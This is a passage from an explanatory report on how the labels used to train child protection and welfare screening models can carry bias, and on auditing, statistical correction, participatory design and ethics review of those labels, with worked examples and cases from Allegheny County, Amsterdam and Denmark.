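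Drawing on their work at Facebook, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) note in *Fairness On The Ground* that fairness researchers often acknowledge that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* shows how much damage this bias can do. The researchers took American census data used to predict who earns over $50,000 and changed the labels of 20 percent of the high-earning women in the training data to "low", but left the test data unchanged. The gap between the shares of high-earning men and women that the model correctly identified grew from 8 to 21 percentage points. Removing 80 percent of the women from the training data, by contrast, left the gap at 9 points. The researchers warn that such bias can easily go unnoticed when the test data share it, as an agency's test data normally do.

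### What the label should measure and where it came from

An auditor starts by writing down what the label is meant to measure. "Risk to the child" is too vague to check a label against. "Serious injury or lasting neglect within a year if nobody intervenes" specifies the harms, the period and the assumption about services, so the auditor can see that "in foster care within two years" measures something else.

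Bakalar and colleagues separate questions about a system's aims, the policy that turns those aims into rules, and whether people and models apply the rules as intended. Suppose a manual tells caseworkers to uphold an allegation of neglect whenever a home has no heating. A caseworker who does this for a family that cannot pay its gas bill has applied the rule correctly. If that label is unfair, the county needs to change the rule, and more training for caseworkers would not help.

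The auditor then finds out who assigned each label, which rules were in force on that date and how the case entered the data. Rotterdam declined to disclose how cases entered its data. With all three facts, an auditor can calculate the share of positive labels for each office, period and route of entry. If that share jumps in the month a law changed, the jump probably reflects the new law rather than a change in the families.

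This step should also include the written notes. Saxena and colleagues found that caseworkers' forms and notes were often inconsistent, and conclude that neither fully describes a family. They want the focus to shift from what caseworkers decide to how they decide it and how to improve that process.

### Two caseworkers and 100 files

Next, experienced caseworkers relabel a sample of old files without seeing the original decision, what happened afterwards or each other's answers. Suppose two caseworkers each mark 30 of 100 files "act" and agree on 80 files.

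| | Second caseworker: act | Second caseworker: do not act |
|---|---|---|
| First caseworker: act | 20 | 10 |
| First caseworker: do not act | 10 | 60 |

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Two people who each marked 30 files at random would both choose "act" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of files and "do not act" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent, so they would agree on 58 percent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement from 1960, corrects for this:

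kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. These caseworkers achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. For 40 families, at least one caseworker wanted to act, but the caseworkers agreed on only 20 of those. For the other 20, the label would depend on which caseworker got the file.

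The simple rate of agreement can hide this problem. If each caseworker had marked only 10 files, with none in common, they would still have agreed on 80 files. But chance agreement would have been 82 percent, and kappa would have been −0.11.

Kappa does not show which caseworker is right or why they disagree. In the example, each wanted to act on 10 families that the other would have left alone, which looks like inconsistency. Suppose instead that the first caseworker marks 40 files and the second marks 20 of those same 40. They still agree on 80 files, and kappa is almost unchanged at 0.55. But now all the disagreements go one way, as they would if the first caseworker had a lower threshold for action. An auditor should therefore report both kappa and the direction of the disagreements, separately for each group.

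A kappa of 1 also doesn't rule out prejudice, because two caseworkers who share a prejudice will agree. An auditor can detect this by adapting the correspondence experiment from hiring research, in which researchers send employers applications that are identical except for the name. The auditor would give half of the reviewers a file with one family name and the other half the same file with a different family name. If the first half chooses "act" significantly more often, the name is affecting the labels, regardless of which decision was right.

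Hiding a person's group from reviewers is difficult. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) used language models to remove signs of gender, such as names and pronouns, from applications to a master's programme. A statistical model could still predict the applicants' gender from what remained, with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

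An auditor who knows the truth about a sample of cases can separate the labellers' skill from their threshold for marking a case as harmful. Bakalar and colleagues do this with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. It assumes that each labeller gets a noisy impression of how serious a case is and marks the case if the impression is strong enough. Suppose labellers mark 84 percent of the truly harmful cases in group A and 16 percent of the harmless ones, compared with 93 and 31 percent in group B. If impressions follow bell curves of equal width, the average harmful and harmless cases are two standard deviations apart in both groups, so the labellers distinguish them equally well. But they demand less evidence against group B, because their threshold is only 0.5 standard deviations above the average harmless case there, compared with 1 in group A.

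### Health costs as a measure of illness

The fourth step is to compare people from different groups who have the same score, using a measure that did not come from the label. The best-known example is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose which patients with complex needs would get extra help. It predicted the cost of each patient's care and treated that cost as a measure of illness. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The health system spent less on Black patients because they had less access to care.

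*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* reports that removing this disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, so the usual test would not have revealed the problem.

In child protection, the same comparison could show the opposite error. If Black children had fewer later injuries than white children with the same risk score, that would suggest the label overstated the danger to Black children. An auditor would need a measure like the index of harm that Grimon and Mills built from hospital records. The designers of Allegheny County's tool ran a similar test, but they compared high-risk children with other children of the same race, not children of different races with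 equal scores.

The independent measure can be biased too. Doctors probably miss more illness in Black patients because access to care is unequal, so the true gap in the health study was probably larger than measured. In child protection, unequal access would make the result harder to interpret, because fewer recorded injuries among Black children could mean that they were safer or that their families went to hospital less often.

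### Training on another label

Finally, the auditor retrains the model on a different label, with the same cases and features, and checks who moves above or below the cut-off. This need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared three labels for the health algorithm (chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs) using 1,024 patients, about 3 percent of those available, and reported that its method could identify the least biased label from a sample of this size.

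*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, makes such a comparison with 46,544 calls to Allegheny County's hotline from before the county had a screening tool. One model was trained to predict foster care and another to predict the hotline workers' decisions. The foster-care model often gave low priority to families in which an investigator later upheld the allegation or the county offered services. The model of workers' decisions found many more of these families but was much worse at predicting foster care.

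The choice of label therefore changed which families ranked highest but had only a modest effect on the racial mix. Among the quarter of calls with the highest scores, 48.8 percent involved a Black child under the foster-care model and 51.9 percent under the model of workers' decisions, compared with 40.5 percent of all calls.

### Learning from experts when they agree

De-Arteaga and colleagues also tried to combine the two labels. They wanted to use the workers' decisions where workers consistently agreed and the recorded outcome everywhere else. But only one worker had decided each call, so the researchers could not measure agreement directly. They estimated it in three steps:

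1. They trained a model to predict the workers' decisions and picked out the calls for which it was at least 95 percent sure.
2. They calculated how much each of these predictions would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more, and dropped calls whose predictions depended on only a few workers.
3. For the remaining calls, they replaced the outcome label with the workers' decision.

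In Allegheny, the combined label made the model considerably better at finding families with upheld allegations or a need for services, and the model still predicted foster care about as well. The combined label can also help where workers always screen out a certain kind of call. Those calls have no outcomes to learn from, but the model can learn from the workers' agreement.

The method assumes that experts are right when they agree, but this cannot be confirmed from the data. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested what happens when experts agree and are wrong, using real emergency-room records and simulated decisions about which patients needed priority. The table shows how well each model identified those patients, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

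| Simulated bias | Outcome label only | Experts' decisions only | Combined label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the experts turn down every woman | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All experts turn down 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| One expert sees 95% of the women and turns them all down | 0.795 | 0.615 | 0.801 |
| All experts turn down every woman | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

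The combined label still worked when prejudice was strong, as long as some experts did not share it or did not always act on it. When every expert rejected every woman, the method treated their agreement as knowledge and performed far worse than the outcome label alone.

The researchers suggest watching for a large change in how often the model selects each group once it uses the combined label. The change was by far the largest in the last case, but selection rates also changed somewhat in the cases where the method worked. A large change is therefore a reason to investigate but does not prove bias. In Allegheny, the racial mix hardly changed, which is mildly reassuring. De-Arteaga and colleagues say they are not recommending the method for use in child protection.

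### Giving past cases different weights

Other methods try to correct a biased label without replacing it. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the true labels satisfy a fairness rule chosen in advance, such as equal rates of positives in every group. They also assume that officials tried to be accurate, so that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as the bias allows. With the rule of equal rates, these assumptions imply that within each group

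odds of a true positive = odds of a recorded positive × k,

where k is the same for everyone in the group. If k is 0.5, a type of family with an 80 percent chance of an upheld allegation (odds of 4) has a corrected chance of 67 percent (odds of 2). A type with a 50 percent chance has a corrected chance of 33 percent.

To find the correction, the computer trains a model, compares how often the model flags each group, changes the weights of the past cases and trains again until the rates match. Jiang and Nachum prove that, if their assumptions hold, training on the weighted cases is equivalent to training on the true labels with a somewhat different mix of cases. In their experiments on standard datasets, the method could outperform earlier ones.

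Both assumptions could easily fail in a public agency. If children in group B really are in danger more often, forcing the rates to match hides some of that danger, a risk Amsterdam also took with its reweighting. And if caseworkers are harsh only towards the poorest families in group B, a single k corrects the poorest too little and the others too much.

The right correction also depends on how the bias arose. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) analyses a case in which officials wrongly label some of one group's positives as negative. In this case, reweighting the data can recover the best possible model, and so can requiring the model to recognise the same share of recorded positives in each group. But also requiring equal false positive rates can rule out the best model. Even a perfect model will appear to make false positives in the group with the faulty labels, because it will correctly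 flag people whom officials had wrongly marked negative.

### Leaving information out

Removing features can reduce the effect of a biased label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of predicting crime from arrests. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of offenders. If crime varies little between areas, the person is also less likely to offend again, yet may be more likely to be arrested again. In that case, a model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests will raise the person's score when it should lower it.

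Let Y* be the construct the label is meant to measure, Y the recorded label, Z a feature and X the other features. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that dropping Z improves predictions of Y* if, among people with the same X, Z tends to rise with Y but fall with Y*, or the reverse. The proof assumes that Z enters the prediction linearly. If the label contains only random error, the usual advice to include more information still holds.

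The idea was tested on the health data, which record both cost and illness. Two models were trained to predict costs, one with 150 features and the other with 128, leaving out past costs and demographics. The smaller model found more patients with at least three chronic diseases. It also enrolled more Black patients, however many places were available.

A hotline model might have a similar problem with families who use many public services, because more professionals see and can report them. Of two families with the same number of past calls, the more closely observed one may well be safer. But a county cannot check this without a measure of actual danger, and the feature will improve results on the usual accuracy test because it helps to predict the label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample or, if that is impossible, testing how the answer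 changes under a range of plausible assumptions.

Isley and colleagues go further and choose every feature from a list of criteria. Models that process documents usually convert the text into long strings of numbers called embeddings, which also capture signs of gender. The researchers took 1,112 real applications and treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale of 4 to 20, as correct. They created biased labels by raising men's scores by an average of up to 2.5 points and lowering women's by the same amount. With the largest bias, their formula implies that changing an application's signs of gender from female to male would raise the model's score by about 3.9 points. Hardly any women remained in the top 20 percent.

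The researchers then worked with admissions staff to list 396 relevant measures, such as grades and work experience, and had a language model score every application on them. Gender was much harder to predict from these measures (a score of 0.62) than from ordinary embeddings (over 0.99). Changing the signs of gender had almost no effect on the new model's predictions, even with the largest bias. The new model also selected the strongest and most gender-balanced class of all the methods tested.

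This test favored the method because the added bias depended only on gender, which was not on the list. When the researchers instead rewarded applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, the quality of the selected class fell as the reward grew, because the list included subject of study. A child protection list would probably include how well a parent cooperates with the agency. If past caseworkers gave cooperation too much weight, the model would too, and a test that changed only the family's name would not reveal the error.

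### Warning signs in the data

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* proposes a "data bias profile" that an agency can calculate from its own files. It combines three measures: how much smaller one group is than the other, how much harder that group's labels are to predict, and how well the other features predict group membership. The last measure helps show where biased labels would do the most damage. In census income data, a model could identify gender with a score of 0.93, and changing 20 percent of women's positive labels more than doubled the gap. In an employment dataset, the score for identifying race was only 0.68, and the same change had no visible effect.

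When the researchers changed more labels, the measure of label bias rose in nearly all the datasets, though barely in the COMPAS data on reoffending. They offer no threshold for how much bias is too much, and acknowledge that real differences between groups can look like bias. They also randomly selected the positive labels they changed, and random changes make a group's labels harder to predict. A prejudice that follows a clear rule, such as upholding every allegation against parents on food assistance, could make the labels easier to predict, so the measure might miss it.

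### The standard has to come from outside

In the invented county, caseworkers upheld 300 allegations in group B. The county's files would look the same if 200 families had a child in danger and caseworkers wrongly upheld allegations against 12.5 percent of the rest, if 250 did and the error rate was 6.7 percent, or if all 300 did and there were no errors. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) lets developers write such error rates into the training process, but the rates have to come from expert knowledge or from a small sample with both biased and unbiased labels. A computer cannot learn them along with the model, because several combinations of true cases and error rates fit the data equally well.

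This is the main objection to correcting labels statistically. Reweighting to equal rates amounts to choosing the first explanation, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer it. But leaving the labels alone also needs a reason, because it amounts to choosing the third. An agency therefore has to defend its choice whether or not it corrects the labels.

Reinvestigating a sample of cases can sometimes show which explanation is right. If the county reinvestigated 100 of the upheld cases in group B, it should find about 33 safe families under the first explanation, 17 under the second and none under the third. This works well for questions a careful investigator can answer, such as whether a claimant reported the right income. For neglect, the new investigators would also have to decide how bad conditions must be before the state steps in. If they called 33 of the families safe, they might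 have found 33 errors, or they might have a higher threshold than the original caseworkers.

Reviewers can identify some faults without agreeing on a threshold, such as labels that change with the family's name or follow a repealed law. Where careful reviewers disagree about the threshold, an audit can only show how many decisions depend on it. One of the two caseworkers whose disagreements all went one way would act on 40 families in 100, and the other on 20. The county still has to decide what should happen to the 20 families they disagree about.

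## Involving caseworkers and affected people in the choice of label

A county could decide on its own what to do about those 20 families, or it could involve caseworkers and affected people. Participatory design gives them a part in deciding what a system does, including what it predicts. Stapleton and colleagues recount that Scandinavian researchers developed it around the 1970s to give workers more power over the technology they used at work. It has been rare in child protection. Of the 50 publications covered by *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms*, only one involved asking child welfare workers about their concerns and needs.

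### Being told, being asked and being able to refuse

Agencies use the word "participation" for very different amounts of power. Suppose a county plans to train a hotline model on removals. It informs families and caseworkers if it tells them what the model will predict, and consults them if it asks for their views and then decides alone. It shares the design if they help decide whether the label is removal, injury or something else. They can refuse if the county cannot go ahead without their agreement. Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation similarly ranks consultation on late, specific choices below the power to negotiate what a project is for.

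It also matters which decisions participants can influence. Caseworkers might design every detail of the screen that displays a score and still have no say in what the score predicts.

Affected people sometimes oppose an algorithm without being asked to take part in its design. In St. Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers organised against an algorithm meant to identify children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system. Their opposition ended the project, so the choice of label no longer mattered.

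### Two sets of workshops on child protection

*Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019) reports on workshops that researchers from New Zealand and the United States held in 2018 with 83 people, including families in the American child welfare system, agency employees and service providers. Participants were uncomfortable with algorithms largely because they distrusted the existing system, according to a summary by Toi Āria, one of the organisations that ran the study. The researchers recommended greater transparency and better communication.

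These remedies would change how an agency presents a model, but some of the participants' unease concerned what models predict. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022) attributes this unease to decisions built on "deficit-based frameworks", which look for what is wrong with a family. A model trained on removals will look for problems too, however clearly an agency explains it. The workshops were a form of consultation in which Brown and colleagues worked with an agency and asked participants about scenarios tied to particular design choices.

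Stapleton and colleagues wanted to ask whether agencies should use such models at all, so they worked independently of any agency. They held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly parents with experience of the system and caseworkers, plus a few lawyers, psychologists and others. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Twenty-six participants said they did not trust child protection agencies to make unbiased decisions, and one said they did.

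Several of the participants' proposals would require a different label. The head of a private agency, who had grown up in foster care, argued that six earlier cases on a family mean the system failed to help that family six times. She and others wanted to use the data to evaluate agencies, foster homes and services instead of parents. Some participants wanted models to predict families' strengths. Two suggested a tool for teachers and other professionals who must report suspected abuse, which would advise them when not to make a report.

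The agency head also doubted that any model could assess families properly without data on which services they had received, and how much. Her concern came from experience of the work rather than statistics, but it is close to the problem of decision dependence, which made well-served families look safe in the hotline example.

Participants in these workshops could propose any label but could not change the labels agencies use. Stapleton and colleagues acknowledge that agencies have no reason to listen to their suggestions, and that researchers who work with an agency may have more influence, though over fewer choices.

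### Allegheny County's reply

In its 2024 research summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services replied that the concerns raised in these workshops "did not appear justified". It pointed out that participants had not seen evidence that its screening tool and similar ones reduced racial gaps, and that some of their comments were about the child welfare system in general.

The reply is partly persuasive, because a prediction that a tool will widen racial gaps is a factual claim, and later studies suggest that Allegheny's tool narrowed them, though by an uncertain amount. But the three studies the county cites date from December 2022 and 2023, after Stapleton and colleagues published their results. Most of their participants also lived in New York or California and were discussing predictive models in general.

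The evidence on racial gaps does not resolve the complaint about the label either. A county could investigate Black and white families at the same rate using a model that predicts the county's own decisions to remove children, and someone who thinks the model should predict something else would still object.

The county says that input from frontline workers has helped shape its rules for using the score, which set a default decision when the score is high or low. But it also cites interviews in which hotline workers said they did not know what data went into the score and felt that the county discounted their feedback. The county is considering showing workers several scores for different outcomes instead of a single score, which would make the choice of label visible.

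### Amsterdam's Participation Council

Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, a standing body that represents welfare recipients. The council's 15 members include people on benefits and advocates. According to the Pulitzer Center, city employees first presented Smart Check, the model for screening welfare applications, to the council in autumn 2021, about two years after design work began. One member, Anke van der Vliet, recalls wanting to know whether the model would help or harm her.

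The council's feedback led the city to use fewer variables and to leave out age. After two more meetings, the council still opposed the project. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It called the algorithm "disproportionate" because only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The council then withdrew from the process, and the city went ahead with a pilot a year later.

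The council therefore changed the model's features but not its label. The city still trained Smart Check on past investigations, although Sennay Ghebreab, the head of a university laboratory that the city says it consulted, warned that using historical data brings in historical biases.

The council's figure of 3 percent for fraud could have started a discussion of the label. Caseworkers flagged about 7 percent of applicants. Out of 1,000 applicants, they would flag about 70, while about 30 would have committed fraud, so at least 40 of those flagged would not have. The council was judging the project by how much fraud there was to find, while the city wanted to find major errors of any kind. Rotterdam's label had also failed to separate fraud clearly from other errors.

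Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the council would ever have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. Van der Vliet agrees that members distrusted it from the start. But the council might still have supported an algorithm with a different target. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why the city did not build one to find people who were entitled to benefits and had not applied. That system would need a different label, and officials would visit people for a different reason.

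The city's elected council had even less influence. Its members learned of the project in the month the pilot began, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote. The city ended the pilot because its results were biased, not because the Participation Council had objected.

### Danish caseworkers and a different aim

Participants had more effect on the aim of a Danish project on decision support for public services, in which caseworkers and researchers moved away from predicting risk (Møller et al., 2020). This is a bigger change than removing a variable, because a system that no longer predicts risk doesn't need a label for it.

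In related research on Danish job placement, Flügge and co-authors found that caseworkers saw AI as valuable when it helped them make a case to managers, for example for extra resources for a client, or to unemployed people when choosing a job placement programme. A risk score does little for either purpose. A caseworker who wants to justify an expensive course needs evidence that it has helped similar people, so the useful label would be what happened to people after each programme. These outcomes would be hard to compare, because caseworkers did not assign people to programmes at random.

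An unemployed person may not want what helps a caseworker persuade them. Stapleton and colleagues class the study by Møller and colleagues with research that involved affected groups but gave them no power over broader design decisions. Flügge, Hildebrandt and Möller (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision Making in Public Services*, also treat citizens' and caseworkers' ideas of trust and transparency as separate subjects to investigate.

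### A guidebook for the first meeting

Amsterdam's council joined late, and a community advocate in another study said people usually give feedback when "the tool is already created". Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) wrote *The Situate AI Guidebook* to start this discussion while an agency is still deciding whether to build anything. They developed it over eight months with 32 people: 7 agency leaders, 7 developers and analysts, 7 frontline workers and 11 community advocates.

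The guidebook contains 132 questions, 52 of them about goals and intended use. For one question, staff imagine that the tool does a perfect job of improving its target outcome, then consider what problems this might create elsewhere. Like the Oracle Test described earlier, this question separates the choice of target from the accuracy of the model. After the discussion, a facilitator writes a report with the group's recommendation, its reasons and the main counter-arguments. The agency then publishes the report for comment.

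Another question is whether definitions in the data have changed over time, such as whether "reunification" has always meant a child's return to the parent. This question belongs to the section on data and modelling, for which Kawakami and colleagues suggest inviting only AI practitioners. An agency should invite caseworkers too, because those who were working when a definition changed are more likely to know about it.

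The current version is for agency staff and does not directly support discussions with community members, although advocates wanted to take part. Frontline workers worried about speaking up in front of managers, and one suggested that they first meet on their own and then bring a written summary of their concerns to the wider group.

A discussion guide does not give anyone the power to refuse a request for a model. One analyst recalled managers asking for a model to find fraud where nobody yet suspected it. The analyst's team tried to dissuade them because the model would produce many false alarms and more referrals than the agency could investigate, but the managers asked for it anyway. The four agencies in the study planned to pilot the guidebook, and Kawakami and colleagues left the question of how well it works in practice to future research.

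### Deciding what counts as progress

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) started from a problem chosen by a large Canadian child welfare agency, and two of the agency's staff were co-authors. The agency worried that some families stayed involved with it for too long, so the project tracked families' progress towards agreed goals instead of predicting maltreatment.

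The researchers gave a language model, Llama 3.1, about 6,000 case notes from 100 families and asked it whether each note showed work on an activity in the family's service plan. They compared its answers with labels that the first author had assigned by hand. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.60 for the shortest cases but 0.40 and 0.47 for the two groups of longest cases, where workers would most want help. In long cases, new problems such as an arrest often made the written goals obsolete.

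The staff co-authors helped decide the difficult labels. In one family, the plan said the agency would get separated parents to work with a mediator. The parents kept fighting, so the caseworker reluctantly mediated between them herself. From a management perspective, the note about this might not count as progress on the plan, because mediation was not her job. But caseworkers often do this kind of work to build trust with a family, so it might also count. The note's training label would depend on that judgment.

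Here, participants influenced what the label meant. However, Moon and colleagues do not describe any families taking part, and a parent might reject the agency's idea of progress. The study also did not test whether using the model would help families or shorten their cases.

### Who speaks, and for whom?

Workshop groups are small and rarely representative. Stapleton and colleagues recruited participants through contacts and a parents' organisation, so people with strong views may have been more likely to join. The participants included few former foster children or adoptees and nobody under 18. This matters in child protection because parents under investigation and children in danger may want different things.

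A small group of families can help an agency find errors in its labels, but it cannot settle how a whole county weighs needless visits against preventable injuries. Suppose one family in ten has experienced a particular fault in the labels, such as a finding of neglect based on a missed appointment. A random group of 15 families would include at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79 percent, and one person is enough to point out a fault that an auditor can then check in the files. But if 9 of the 15 families would accept more needless visits to prevent an injury, the share among all families could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 80 percent. Volunteers are an even weaker basis for estimating that share.

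Participants also disagree with each other. In one of Stapleton and colleagues' workshops, all four participants worked in child welfare and favoured abolishing the current system, but two of them still saw a place for predictive tools. A parent in another workshop wanted to reform the system and abolish the tools. Some participants wanted models to direct services to families, while others feared that this would expose more families to surveillance.

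*Public(s)-in-the-Loop* (2022) argues for pluralism and deliberation in such contentious areas. Kawakami and colleagues planned to require consensus but dropped this because participants thought it impractical and unnecessary. An agency can instead record the disagreement and train a model on each proposed label to show which families would move above or below the cut-off. Someone still has to choose the label, but they would know who objects and why.

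Consulting caseworkers is also difficult because they produced many of the labels. Someone who has upheld allegations of neglect for 20 years may see nothing wrong with how the office defines neglect, so asking only caseworkers could reinforce an old practice. However, the workers in Stapleton and colleagues' study criticised their agencies more than the researchers expected, though critics may have been more willing to take part. Caseworkers also know things that the files omit, such as the distinction between "light" and "heavy" clients at the Danish job centre. An agency can use that knowledge by asking caseworkers to explain the labels, and can have families and independent reviewers help judge those labels so that caseworkers don't approve their own past decisions.

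### Has participation improved a label?

None of these projects shows that participation changed a label and thereby improved people's lives. Allegheny County came closest to changing a label in response to its users when it stopped predicting repeat calls, partly because hotline staff often doubted the high scores. But the designers made that choice. The county also changed its screening rules at the same time, so nobody can attribute later results to the new label alone.

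New York researchers worked with homelessness outreach practitioners to define a label for progress towards a housing application, but they did not show that more people found homes as a result.

Allegheny's experience with Hello Baby, its predictive tool for preventive services, is also inconclusive. In a question-and-answer session published by GSA (2024), a US government agency, a speaker said that local stakeholders had trusted the project team enough to let it proceed. The speaker added that the tool was not increasing referrals to child welfare and that early evidence suggested it was reducing case openings. Even if both results hold up, they do not show what would have happened without the stakeholders' involvement.

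A trial like the one in Colorado could test the idea. Some teams would see scores from a model whose label the agency chose alone, and others would see scores from a model whose label caseworkers and families helped choose. Researchers could then use hospital records to compare children's injuries between the two groups. But participants who wanted the system to keep families together, or to get them help sooner, would not accept injuries as the only measure of success, so they would also need a say in choosing the measures.

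## Ethical and legal review of the values in a label

An agency that consults families and caseworkers about its label will hear conflicting answers, and someone then has to weigh them. One way to do this is a value-sensitive review, in which reviewers examine the value judgements in a system's design before or during its use. The idea comes from value sensitive design, a method that the information scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues began developing in the 1990s. The method has three parts, and designers move back and forth between them. In the conceptual part, they identify the people a system affects, including those who never use it, and work out which of their values conflict. In the empirical part, they use interviews, surveys and data to find out what these people think and do. In the technical part, they examine how the design's features support some values and hinder others.

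### Removal or injury as the label

Suppose a county must choose between two labels for its hotline model: removal of the child from home within two years, or hospital admission for injury in the same period. Hotline workers will use the score, but it will also affect children, parents and siblings. Nearly all of them want children to be safe. They may also want families to stay together, or the agency to keep out of their medical records. The two labels serve these values differently.

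| | Removal from home | Hospital admission for injury |
|---|---|---|
| What it favours | Protection from dangers an agency can prove in court, including severe neglect | Protection from serious physical harm |
| What it overlooks | The harm of separating a child from its parents, and danger in families nobody investigated | Neglect and emotional abuse that cause no injury |
| Whose judgement it contains | Caseworkers and judges | Doctors, and parents who decide whether to go to hospital |
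| Misleading positives | Removals that support at home could have prevented | Ordinary accidents |

For the empirical part, reviewers could show people two of the invented files from the hotline example. Leo came to school hungry and went into foster care but was never injured. Zoe's report was screened out, and a hospital later admitted her with an injury. People who think the tool should have put Zoe first have a reason to prefer the injury label, while those who think Leo needed meals rather than a foster home may reject both labels, because neither records whether a family needed help.

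The technical part would show what each choice requires. Zoe has no removal label, because nobody investigated her case. She has an injury label only if the county links hospital records to child protection files, which would reduce families' privacy somewhat. The county could also count either event as a positive, but the model would treat one removal as equal to one injury. Two separate scores would avoid that, though each hotline worker would have to decide how much weight to give them.

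### The ethics review in Allegheny County

Allegheny County asked two academics, Tim Dare of the University of Auckland and Eileen Gambrill of the University of California, Berkeley, to review the planned design of its screening tool. Their *Ethical Analysis* (2017) concluded that using the tool was ethically appropriate, subject to the recommendations they made.

Dare and Gambrill's main argument is that the tool's errors matter only in comparison with those of the alternatives, because the county will go on deciding which families to investigate with or without a model. They state that predictive models make fewer errors than older risk-assessment forms and even very good professionals. Fewer errors mean fewer families under false suspicion and fewer children left in danger. They therefore find it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument against" using the most accurate instrument, and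 see "significant ethical issues" in not using it.

Their conditions were that staff have training and room for their own judgement, that families receive supportive rather than punitive help, and that the county keep monitoring the tool. They also warned the county not to treat the tool as an opportunity to cut resources for child protection.

Dare and Gambrill never discuss what the score predicts. They come closest in their remarks on race, where they report that Black children were more likely than white children to be the subject of calls and to go into foster care. These were the two events the first version of the tool predicted. They write that the difference might be ethically problematic if it reflected bias rather than need. But they treat this as a problem with the data in general and do not ask whether the county should predict something else.

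They also argue that biased data do less damage in child protection than in policing. A police model may lead officers to search young Black men because officers searched them before. In child protection, a high score at the hotline leads to a home visit, where a professional can discover that the family's risk is low. Any intervention is also meant to help the family.

This is a reasonable argument for a visit but a weak defence of the label. The professionals who are supposed to correct a misleading score also make the decisions that lead to removal, and the model is trained on removals. In the Michigan research that Rittenhouse and colleagues cite, most of the racial gap in foster care arose in decisions made after screening. If Allegheny is similar, the professionals' decisions are also a source of the bias they are supposed to correct. A parent who could lose a child also may not regard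 the visit as help.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017) accepts the ethical analysis's conclusions and singles out the accuracy argument as the most important, but does not discuss the label. The county did not regard consent or privacy as a concern, because hotline staff could already see all the data the tool used. It gave staff three hours of training, hired two organisations to evaluate the tool and planned to revisit the model within a year.

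The department's response said the score "should never override the workers' clinical judgment", but from the start the county required staff to screen in the highest-scoring calls unless a supervisor intervened. The reviewers had also noted evidence that compulsory field screens, which gather more information about a family before the screening decision, reduced racial disparities. The county lowered the age limit for compulsory screens, which on its own would mean fewer of them, but let staff order one for a child of any age.

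### Accurate at predicting what?

The accuracy argument depends on which outcome the tool predicts accurately. Suppose a hotline receives reports on 1,000 children. Courts later remove 100 of them from their homes, and 100 suffer serious harm, but the two groups only partly overlap. Two tools each flag 100 children.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged children whom courts removed | 60 | 40 |
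| Flagged children who suffered serious harm | 30 | 50 |
| Correct predictions of removal | 92% | 88% |
| Correct predictions of harm | 86% | 90% |

The county can measure how accurately each tool predicts removal but not how accurately it predicts harm, because nobody records all the harm. It will conclude that tool A is more accurate, and Dare and Gambrill's argument will seem to oblige the county to use it. But they valued accuracy because it would protect children and spare families, and tool B does both better. When Coston, Mishler and colleagues tested two models on Allegheny's calls, the usual accuracy test similarly favoured the model that ignored the effect of services.

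Even a tool that predicted harm accurately would leave a value judgement to make, because two tools can make the same number of errors but different kinds. Dare and Gambrill list, among common biases in professional decisions, the tendency to see a failure to act as less harmful than a wrongful act such as a needless removal. A county that gives extra weight to needless removals may be making a mistake, or it may have a considered view about state power over families. Under the threshold formula, that view raises the threshold for action. By listing the tendency as a bias, Dare and Gambrill settled a question of value while appearing to describe a flaw in reasoning.

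The factual premise is also less certain now, because the tool's apparent advantage over hotline staff disappeared in the corrected data from Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues.

The comparative part of the argument still holds. Hotline workers without a tool also apply values that nobody voted on, and in the Colorado trial, giving teams a removal score probably reduced harm to children. Critics of the removal label therefore need to propose a better alternative. But the alternatives should include the same model trained on a different label, which Dare and Gambrill did not consider.

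### Design choices as public policy

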